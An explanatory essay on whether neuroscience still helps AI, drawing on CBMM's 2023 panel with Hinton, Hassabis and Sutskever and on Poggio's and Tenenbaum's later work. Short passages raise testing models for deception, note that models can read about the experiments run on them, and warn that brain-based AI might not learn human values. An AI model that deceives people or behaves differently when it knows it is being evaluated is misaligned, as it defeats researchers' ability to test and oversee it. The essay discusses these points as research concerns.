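Three of the people most responsible for the success of large neural networks made these arguments at CBMM's tenth-anniversary symposium, held on October 6 and 7, 2023. Hassabis, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, joined the October 7 panel, *Research on Intelligence in the Age of AI*, by video. Poggio chaired the panel. David Siegel, a co-founder of the hedge fund Two Sigma, and Pietro Perona, a vision researcher at Caltech and Amazon, were in the room. CBMM later posted a recording and transcript (CBMM, 2023).

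For 50 years Hinton had thought that making AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but he said, "I no longer really believe that." That spring, while thinking about energy-efficient computers, he had concluded that digital networks were probably a better form of intelligence than brains. Engineers can make many copies of a network that behave identically, and each connection holds far more knowledge than a connection in the brain. He suggested that such a system uses too much energy for evolution to have produced it.

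He also challenged a common reason for studying human learning, which is that people need far fewer examples than machines. In his view, researchers had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that started out knowing nothing. If the student competes with a large language model on a new task, the difference is much smaller. The correction is fair, but it leaves out that the model has already trained on vastly more text than any student could read.

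Hassabis dated his change of view to four or five years earlier, when the scaling laws seemed to be holding. Before that, he would have expected AI to need a body or a simulated world to learn abstract concepts. "It just turns out, there is this other way to do it," he said. He compared text on the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, without which, he said, people would have had to jump straight to nuclear or solar power. Sutskever later called the data "a fossil fuel". On this account, scaling succeeded partly because people had already written so much, and the brain could still be a good guide where such data is lacking. Hassabis still saw room for ideas from neuroscience, such as ideas about memory, but thought that "perhaps the peak of that has passed now".

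Sutskever was more open to new ideas. He thought AI might borrow "one or two or three more" big ones from neuroscience, but that choosing them would take "great skill and incredible taste". Neuroscientists have collected an enormous number of facts about neurons, and it isn't obvious which ones matter for intelligence. He would not advise anyone to just copy the brain. The computer scientist Zhi-Hua Zhou similarly recommends neuroscience, in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, as a source of directions to try rather than of methods.

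All three said that neuroscience had helped AI. Hinton credited it with the basic idea that big networks of simple units could learn complicated things by changing the strengths of their connections. He also gave two smaller examples. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, came from thinking about neurons that sometimes fail to fire. The rectified linear unit, which outputs zero unless its input is positive, came from neuroscientists who told him that the older mathematical units were poor models of neurons. Hassabis named reinforcement learning and the replay of memories, and Sutskever named the artificial neuron itself. Hinton also described one idea still to come, connections that change strength quickly and temporarily. He thought AI had not adopted them because current hardware runs them inefficiently.

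Hassabis therefore came closest to saying that neuroscience has little left to contribute, and Hinton came closest to saying that resemblance to the brain no longer helps. These were informed opinions rather than experimental results, and Hassabis and Sutskever were helping to run companies that had invested heavily in scaling. The evidence from the center's researchers was mixed. DiCarlo's simulated V1 made vision networks more robust, which counts against Hinton's view. In Gokce and Schrimpf's experiments, the lead of brainlike designs shrank, which fits his view better, although those experiments measured similarity to the brain rather than usefulness.

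### Replies in the room

Siegel gave the most direct answer. He said the center's work was "not meant to be, let's make commercial AI better", and that it didn't matter to him if neuroscience had no more to offer AI. He asked the audience to remember looking up at the stars as children, and said people study the universe because they want to know why they are here, not to build a better search engine. He described studying intelligence as the same kind of basic research. Poggio replied that he "could not agree more".

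This is a good reason to fund the center, but it is only half the reason given in 2013. Poggio had told MIT News that researchers could start applying what they knew about the brain "to the design of intelligent machines". The award abstract on Grantome promised robots that would care for the elderly, drive cars and help small manufacturers. The center's mission statement, *Our Vision*, lists among its aims making smarter machines and basing an engineering practice on understanding human intelligence. The abstract allowed decades for the largest benefits, and it put understanding the human brain at the center of the scientific case. Siegel was right that understanding had always been a goal, but he left out the promise that studying the brain would help engineers build intelligent machines, which scaling had put in doubt.

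Hassabis said that he hadn't seen major leaps in neuroscience recently and that the field needed to ask better questions. Another reply then came from an audience member whom Poggio called on as "Jim". This was almost certainly DiCarlo, because Poggio also called him Jim when introducing another panel that day, and DiCarlo made the same argument there. Jim said that some neuroscientists already used AI models as their best predictions of what the brain does, designed experiments to test those predictions, and posted the results as benchmarks for the next models. He admitted that it was unclear how to get from there to a deeper understanding, that the work was expensive, and that the field rewards laboratories for explaining a single result rather than for building shared tests. His answer gives AI a valuable role in neuroscience, but it doesn't show that neuroscience still improves AI.

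DiCarlo's own panel had come closer to that question. He asked five researchers whether AI models already included the most important discoveries from neuroscience and cognitive science and, according to CBMM's transcript, summed up their answers as "everybody said false". Koch pointed to the roughly 100 types of cell in any area of the cortex, which standard networks do not include. Kreiman mentioned how the brain learns and its many sideways and top-down connections. Ila Fiete, an MIT neuroscientist, wanted to know how brain circuits organize themselves as they grow. Kanwisher asked for stricter tests of the models instead of naming a missing part.

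But these researchers were mostly judging networks as models of the brain. A model may need many cell types to explain a brain disorder but not to write good software. When an audience member at the later panel asked about cell types, Hinton guessed that evolution had added many small tricks and that an intelligent system could do well with far fewer.

Hassabis proposed that the center work out what the largest models could do, how they did it and how to test them, including whether they were capable of deception. He told it not to worry about the race to build these models, because the leading companies would give researchers access to theirs. He thought the field needed about 100 times as much research on the inner workings of models. The techniques could come from neuroscience and from psychophysics, the measurement of how perception and behavior respond to controlled changes. Sutskever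 agreed that evaluation was a good job for academics, since large models were sometimes brilliant and sometimes failed in strange ways.

The proposal would use the center's skills well even if AI had nothing more to learn from the brain. But it would make the center's research depend on access that companies could withdraw. Another problem, Hinton noted, is that models with web search can read about the experiments people run on them. Poggio wanted theory as well as testing. He pointed out that Volta's battery led to useful inventions within about 20 years, while Maxwell's much later theory of electromagnetism made still more possible.

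### Poggio's question about conjectures

Near the end, Poggio asked whether existing models or their successors, "say GPT-5 or so", would be able to state a new, non-trivial mathematical conjecture within five years. He specified that they would not have to prove it.

Sutskever answered, "Are you sure that the current model cannot do it?" Poggio said he wasn't. Hinton said he had asked GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb, and that it had recognized that both involve a chain reaction, which most people miss.

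Hassabis guessed that what Poggio asked for was not possible. He distinguished between averaging known examples, extending them to something new, and true invention. He gave a surprising move in Go as an example of extension, and the creation of Go itself or a great mathematician's new conjecture as examples of invention. He thought current systems lacked something needed for invention, but expected future ones to manage it. Poggio agreed.

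Sutskever then said existing networks were "clearly and unquestionably creative", though not as creative as the most creative people in every field. He called the case of conjectures "a bit tricky". When Poggio brought up inventing group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, Sutskever objected that this was a much higher bar. Siegel said nobody had a good way to measure creativity. Hinton allowed that models might not yet produce "profound new mathematical conjectures", but said this didn't mean they wouldn't in 20 years.

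Poggio's five years run until October 2028, but in mathematics AI has already gone far beyond what the panel discussed. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By early 2026, AI systems were solving open problems left by Paul Erdős, and later that year they proved conjectures that specialists had worked on for decades. Hinton had recalled people saying that neural networks would never prove theorems, and he was right to distrust such predictions.

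People had posed those problems, however, so the proofs don't directly answer Poggio's question. Taken literally, his question also set a low standard. In the 1980s a program called Graffiti was already generating conjectures about networks of points and lines that mathematicians found worth proving. A language model that writes a long, original proof has to propose intermediate statements before it can prove them, so models have almost certainly met that standard. Hassabis had something harder in mind, a conjecture good enough to count as an invention. Mathematicians can take years to find out whether a new conjecture is that important, and they can't judge it by counting solved problems.

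## The replies of Poggio, Tenenbaum and others, 2023 to 2026

Poggio and Tenenbaum both accept that scaling has produced remarkable machines, but Poggio replies that nobody can yet explain why they work. Tenenbaum replies that they work very differently from people, and that AI modeled on human thinking would be more reliable and need less data. Poggio's point, even if correct, may not give engineers a reason to study the brain. Tenenbaum's argument depends on whether the AI he proposes can compete with scaled-up systems.

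### Between Volta and Maxwell

In *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) expand the comparison with electricity that Poggio had made at the 2023 panel. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, and James Clerk Maxwell presented his theory of electromagnetism in 1864. In between, engineers built electric motors and laid telegraph lines without a full theory of the forces they were using. Poggio and Gabrieli think AI is now at a similar stage. They write that "engineering intuition and brute force" drive most progress, which they consider "likely unsustainable". They expect a theory to exist because evolution and engineering have both produced intelligence, so the two kinds of intelligence probably share principles. They propose two such principles, sparse compositionality and genericity.

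The comparison sets a high standard. Maxwell's equations also predicted that electromagnetic waves could travel through empty space, and radio followed within a few decades. A theory that only explained why existing networks succeed would be good science, but engineers could reasonably carry on without it.

### How structure saves parameters

In this theory, a function is any rule that turns inputs into an output, such as pixels into the label "cat". It has sparse compositionality if it can be built by combining many simple functions that each take only a few inputs. In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016), which the center funded, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues calculated how much this structure helps deep networks.

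Suppose a network has to approximate a function of d inputs, with an error no greater than ε anywhere. Let m measure how smooth the function is, with smoother functions easier to approximate. If engineers know nothing else about the function, a network with a single layer of units between input and output needs on the order of

N = ε^(−d/m)

parameters. Because d is in the exponent, the number explodes as inputs are added, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. Now suppose that the function combines its inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, like a knockout tournament. This tree contains d − 1 functions of two inputs each, and a deep network with the same layout needs only about

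N = (d − 1) ε^(−2/m).

With eight inputs, m = 2 and an error of 0.1, the single-layer network needs 0.1^(−4) = 10,000 parameters and the deep one needs 7 × 0.1^(−1) = 70, ignoring constants. With 1,000 inputs, m = 1 and the same error, the single-layer network needs 10^1000 parameters and the deep one needs about 100,000.

This result bears on how much convolutional networks owe to the brain. Gershman had argued that their most useful feature was repeating identical filters across the image, which the visual cortex doesn't do. Poggio and colleagues instead attribute the exponential reduction to locality: each unit receives only a few inputs, as neurons in the early visual cortex do. In the eight-input example, the tree structure cuts the count from 10,000 to 70, and using the same function throughout each level would cut it only to 30. So, at least in this theory, the feature that came from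 neuroscience accounts for more of the reduction, though engineers have had it since the 1980s.

### Computable functions and genericity

The saving matters only if real tasks have this compositional structure. Poggio and his colleagues once conjectured that they do because of the brain. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) quotes them as writing that compositionality "is imposed by the wiring of our cortex and is reflected in ...".

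Poggio later made an argument that doesn't depend on claims about the cortex. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including Poggio, 2025) proves that every efficiently computable function has a sparse compositional form. A function is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to compute it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, extends the argument to functions of continuous quantities and shows how to turn them into neural networks.

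The proof relies on the fact that each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, depends on only a few symbols. One can represent each step as a tiny function with at most three inputs and connect its output to the steps that use it, so the whole computation becomes a large network of these functions. Replacing each function with a few artificial neurons gives a deep network that computes the same thing.

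The theorem is so general that little can be inferred from it about any particular task. A fixed power of d, the number of inputs, can still be enormous. With 1,000 inputs, d³ is a billion. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that training can find it. Good encryption, for instance, can be computed efficiently but is designed so that nobody can learn it from examples. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation* also questions whether the quantities that forecasters care about are compositionally sparse. The theorem settles that only for quantities that a computer could calculate efficiently.

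Poggio proposes genericity to explain why training so often succeeds. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which nudges each parameter in whichever direction reduces the error. A tree of multiplications can easily compute the product of dozens of inputs, each either +1 or −1. But no single input helps predict the product, because the other inputs can always reverse its sign, so gradient descent has almost no signal to follow and tends to get stuck. If each input is 1 or 3 instead, raising any one of them always raises the product, which provides a signal for training. Poggio and Gabrieli call a function generic if it doesn't depend on a special choice of zero point. The product of +1s and −1s does depend on one, so it isn't generic. They conjecture that the functions worth learning are generic.

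They describe genericity as "more conjectural" than sparse compositionality. Two months later, a draft of Poggio's lectures posted by Poggio Lab (2026) called both principles "logical inevitabilities". The earlier wording is more accurate, because genericity is an assumption about the tasks that people want networks to learn.

Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, predicts that if the theory is right, engineers should be able to delete most of the connections in certain layers of a transformer with little loss of accuracy. Poggio cites evidence that some large language models tolerate the removal of up to 99% of connections. But a function can have a sparse form even if the trained network that computes it does not. Failure to prune a network would therefore count against Poggio's account of training but not against the theorem.

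Poggio's theory gives the critics little to disagree with about neuroscience. He says it applies fully to AI, because all AI runs on digital computers, but leaves open whether it applies to brains. He thinks it probably covers language and reasoning, but that emotions and drives might not be efficiently computable. He also accepts that finding a sparse solution often requires training a much larger, densely connected network, which helps explain why scaling works. None of these claims depends on facts about neurons. The MIT Quest for Intelligence lists ten of the center's latest technical memos. Most are about the mathematics of artificial networks, and judging by their titles, only one deals with biological learning.

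### "Growing up" and "scaling up"

Tenenbaum (2026) makes the case for studying the mind more directly in *Language Is Not All You Need*, a *Daedalus* essay that contrasts "scaling up" with "growing up". He calls the industry's approach "a bet worth pursuing, at least if you have a trillion dollars", but objects that scaling leaves reasoning and knowledge of the world to emerge at the end of training, whereas children can already model objects and other people to some extent before they talk. He argues that this helps them learn language from far less data.

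In an AI2050 *Community Perspective* interview, he explained why he expects the human approach to generalize better. When COVID appeared, epidemiologists had little data on the new virus, but they could make reasonable predictions from models of how diseases spread. A system that relies on patterns in its data should do worse in situations unlike any it has seen. He doesn't want to copy people in every detail, and points out that engineers who understood aerodynamics built planes and rockets rather than "big birds".

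Brain research gives this view some support. In *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported Fedorenko's finding that the brain's language regions show little activity while people solve logic puzzles or read computer code. Her laboratory has also found that people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their language, can still reason logically. These findings are good evidence that human thinking doesn't depend on language moment by moment. They don't show that a machine has to separate language from thinking, and large language models have advanced considerably without doing so.

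### From a description to a simulation

Tenenbaum's alternative uses language models mainly to translate descriptions into probabilistic programs, which a computer then runs to reach a judgment. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), which Tenenbaum co-wrote, sets out the general method.

In *Grounded physical language understanding with probabilistic programs and simulated worlds* (2023), Zhang, Wong and colleagues applied it to blocks on a table. Suppose someone says that a table has several tall stacks of red blocks near the middle and a few short stacks at the edge, and that fewer than half of the blocks in the short stacks are yellow. If a person bumps the table, will more red or more yellow blocks fall off?

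The language model writes code that fixes what the description specifies and sets everything else at random, such as the exact heights and positions. The computer generates several tables that fit the description, simulates the bump on each, and counts the blocks on the floor. The judgment is the average over a few translations and a few simulations of each. Tenenbaum reports that this method predicted people's answers almost as well as an earlier version that worked from pictures.

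The physics comes from the same kind of simulation as the center's original block-tower study, so language is a new form of input to an older model. The approach has also reached robotics, where *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) discusses it as a forerunner of its own work.

### A small model for each problem

In the blocks study, the researchers still decided in advance that the problem was about physics. Everyday problems don't come sorted by subject, and no one could write a single program covering everything a person might need to think about. Tenenbaum and his colleagues propose that people build a small, temporary model for each problem, containing only what seems relevant. They call a system that does this a model synthesis architecture.

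In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025), Wong, Collins and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on sports. In Tenenbaum's canoe-race example, Val and Gale lose the first race to Sam and Kay, then Val and Harper beat Sam and Ness. The question is how strong Sam is and how hard Sam tried in the first race.

The prototype uses Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters. The model first rewrites each result and question as a line of code, using names such as "lost" and "effort level" that are not yet defined. Next it writes relevant background knowledge in ordinary English: strength varies between athletes, effort varies between races, and the team with the higher average speed wins. It produces eight versions and picks the one it scores highest. Finally it turns that version into a complete program that defines the missing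 terms.

The computer then runs the program many times with random strengths and efforts, and throws away every run that contradicts the reported results. A simpler race between Sam and Val shows how this works. Suppose each rower is equally likely to be weak, with a speed of 1, or strong, with a speed of 2. Each also makes a poor effort in one race out of five, which cuts their speed to 40% of normal. Sam wins outright in 33 of every 100 random runs and is strong in 25 of those 33, so one win raises the chance that Sam is strong from 50% to 76%. The same 33 runs raise the chance that Val made a poor effort from 20% to 52%. All the answers are consistent with each other because they come from the same set of simulated races.

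Wong and colleagues compared the prototype with people in three experiments. In the first, 78 people read detailed rules for tug-of-war, canoe racing or biathlon. In the second, 80 people read only a brief outline and had to fill in the rest. In the third, 20 people invented new facts, such as an athlete who had just taken an energy drink, and another 20 judged nine stories that included those facts. As a baseline, the same language model answered the questions directly or after reasoning in words.

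The prototype's answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants matched the other half. It matched people better than the language model alone did, especially when the stories included invented facts. The language model tended to give upsets too much weight, so one surprising loss could make it rate a good athlete as weak. In the biathlon, though, the two did about equally well.

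These are promising results, but the comparison favors the prototype. Its language model received hand-written example programs for the other sports, while the baseline received only the instructions given to participants. The prototype also couldn't handle facts about timing, such as an injury that affects only later matches, until the researchers supplied an example of how to represent time. Participants disagreed with one another quite a lot, which makes their level of agreement easier to match. The experiments measured whether the answers were humanlike, not whether they were correct.

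### Evidence that AI is uneven

Tenenbaum supports his case with failures of mainstream AI, including one reported by Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023, final version January 2025). They showed five models photographs of towers of two to four blocks and asked whether each tower was stable. People were right 65.6% of the time. GPT-4V, the best model, was only slightly better than chance. Its answers explained about 7% of the variation in people's judgments, whereas the average human answer explained 35% of the variation in individual judgments.

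The best of the models Tenenbaum calls "cutting-edge", GPT-4V and Claude 3, date from 2023 and early 2024. Several generations of models have followed, so we can't infer from this result whether a model from late 2026 would fail. Tenenbaum also contrasts the result with his own system's success on more complicated block scenes, but that system read descriptions, while GPT-4V had to work from photographs. GPT-4V could name the blocks' colors but may have misjudged their positions. A text version of the test would show whether the problem was its reasoning about physics.

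His more recent example is about mathematics. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the AIME, a very hard contest for American high school students. It got less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. No child who could do the AIME would struggle with the easier contest, so this is good evidence that the model's abilities had developed in a different order from a person's. The missing ability may not have been reasoning, because contests for young children often rely on pictures.

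The scores are also a year old. Tenenbaum's example from the previous year was that OpenAI's o1 could do well on the AIME but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. If such gaps close one at a time as models improve, unevenness is a serious inconvenience but not a limit on scaling. To show such a limit, Tenenbaum would need failures that persist across several generations of models, preferably failures that his own approach avoids.

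### What the prototypes owe to scaling

A critic could object that Tenenbaum's systems work only because someone else scaled up a language model first. Meta trained Llama-3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, far more language than any child hears. Tenenbaum answers that the language model only has to understand language, so a much smaller one should be enough. This is plausible for the blocks study, but in the canoe races the language model also supplied the background knowledge, selected the relevant causes and chose between alternatives, which are large parts of what most people would call thinking.

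Wong and colleagues expect leading reasoning models to do better on these tasks by themselves and also to write better programs inside the prototype, but they tested neither prediction. If both improve equally, Tenenbaum's method will remain useful as models grow. If the models catch up without the programs, the programs may still help explain human thinking, but engineers will have little reason to use them.

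The difference between the two approaches is also shrinking in practice. Many commercial AI systems can write a program, run it and use the result. Tenenbaum objects that they treat language as the source of thinking and everything else as a tool, which he considers backward. But a coding assistant that writes a simulation to answer a question does something close to model synthesis. Tenenbaum expects assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code to cut the time needed to program a cognitive model from weeks to a day or less.

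He also argues that his approach has received very little money, and that even "a tiny fraction" of the industry's investment would pay for much larger experiments. The funding figures in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* are consistent with this. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, two startups pursuing other alternatives to language models, each raised more than $1 billion, while Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million.

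Low funding is a fair explanation for the prototypes' small size, but it doesn't show that they would work at a larger one. One obstacle is that throwing away runs that contradict the evidence becomes very wasteful when the evidence is unusual. Wong and colleagues had to halve their number of samples in the third experiment to save time. Better inference methods exist, but nobody has yet demonstrated the promised savings in computation on problems of this kind.

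### Other researchers on what comes next

Some of the people who built today's models have also become less sure that scaling is enough. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as the age of scaling and said, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He was asking for new ideas in general, not a return to neuroscience in particular. Hassabis recently said there was about a 50% chance that AI still needs one or two big ideas. Transformer, which quotes both, found little hard evidence that scaling was about to stop working.

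Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the nonprofit Convergent Research, told the publication Transformer that AI based more closely on neuroscience "might be pretty dangerous". Language models learn from human writing and seem to pick up roughly normal human values from it, while a system that learned only from its own experience might not.

Neuroscientists made a broader case at a workshop in August 2025. In their report, *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out that brains learn over seconds, hours and years. A language model trains for a long time, and then its parameters stay fixed while people use it. The researchers want AI that keeps learning without losing what it already knows, and chips that use far less energy by working more like neurons. Current systems are weak in both areas, and brains show that both goals are possible.

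Their claim that general intelligence requires a body is weaker. They argue that the only agreed examples of general intelligence are humans and other animals, all of which have bodies. But these animals also have cells and a metabolism, and hardly anyone thinks a machine needs those. Hassabis had given up a similar view by the 2023 panel.

### What MIT's Quest for Intelligence continues

The Quest carries on much of this work now that the center has closed. Tenenbaum is its director of science. The Quest helped pay for the model synthesis study, and several of its researchers study how children learn, partly to find out what a machine would need to start with.

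Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist at MIT, created online platforms that let families take part in experiments from home. Her colleague Rebecca Saxe used one to study what holds babies' attention. The babies saw the same animated animals repeatedly, with an occasional new one, while software tracked their gaze. They looked longer at the new animals, in a pattern that matched a probabilistic model of efficient exploration. The study included 144 babies, and Saxe said collecting that much data would once have taken four people's doctorates.

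The Quest's engineers are trying to build similar abilities into machines. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reports that a group led by Mansinghka entered a competition on infant common sense, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Their system inferred what a character probably wanted from what it did, and succeeded on 98% of the tasks. Tenenbaum called such results "very simple first steps". Jacob Andreas, an MIT computer scientist who works with him, said the group would need better tools because building these models by hand is slow.
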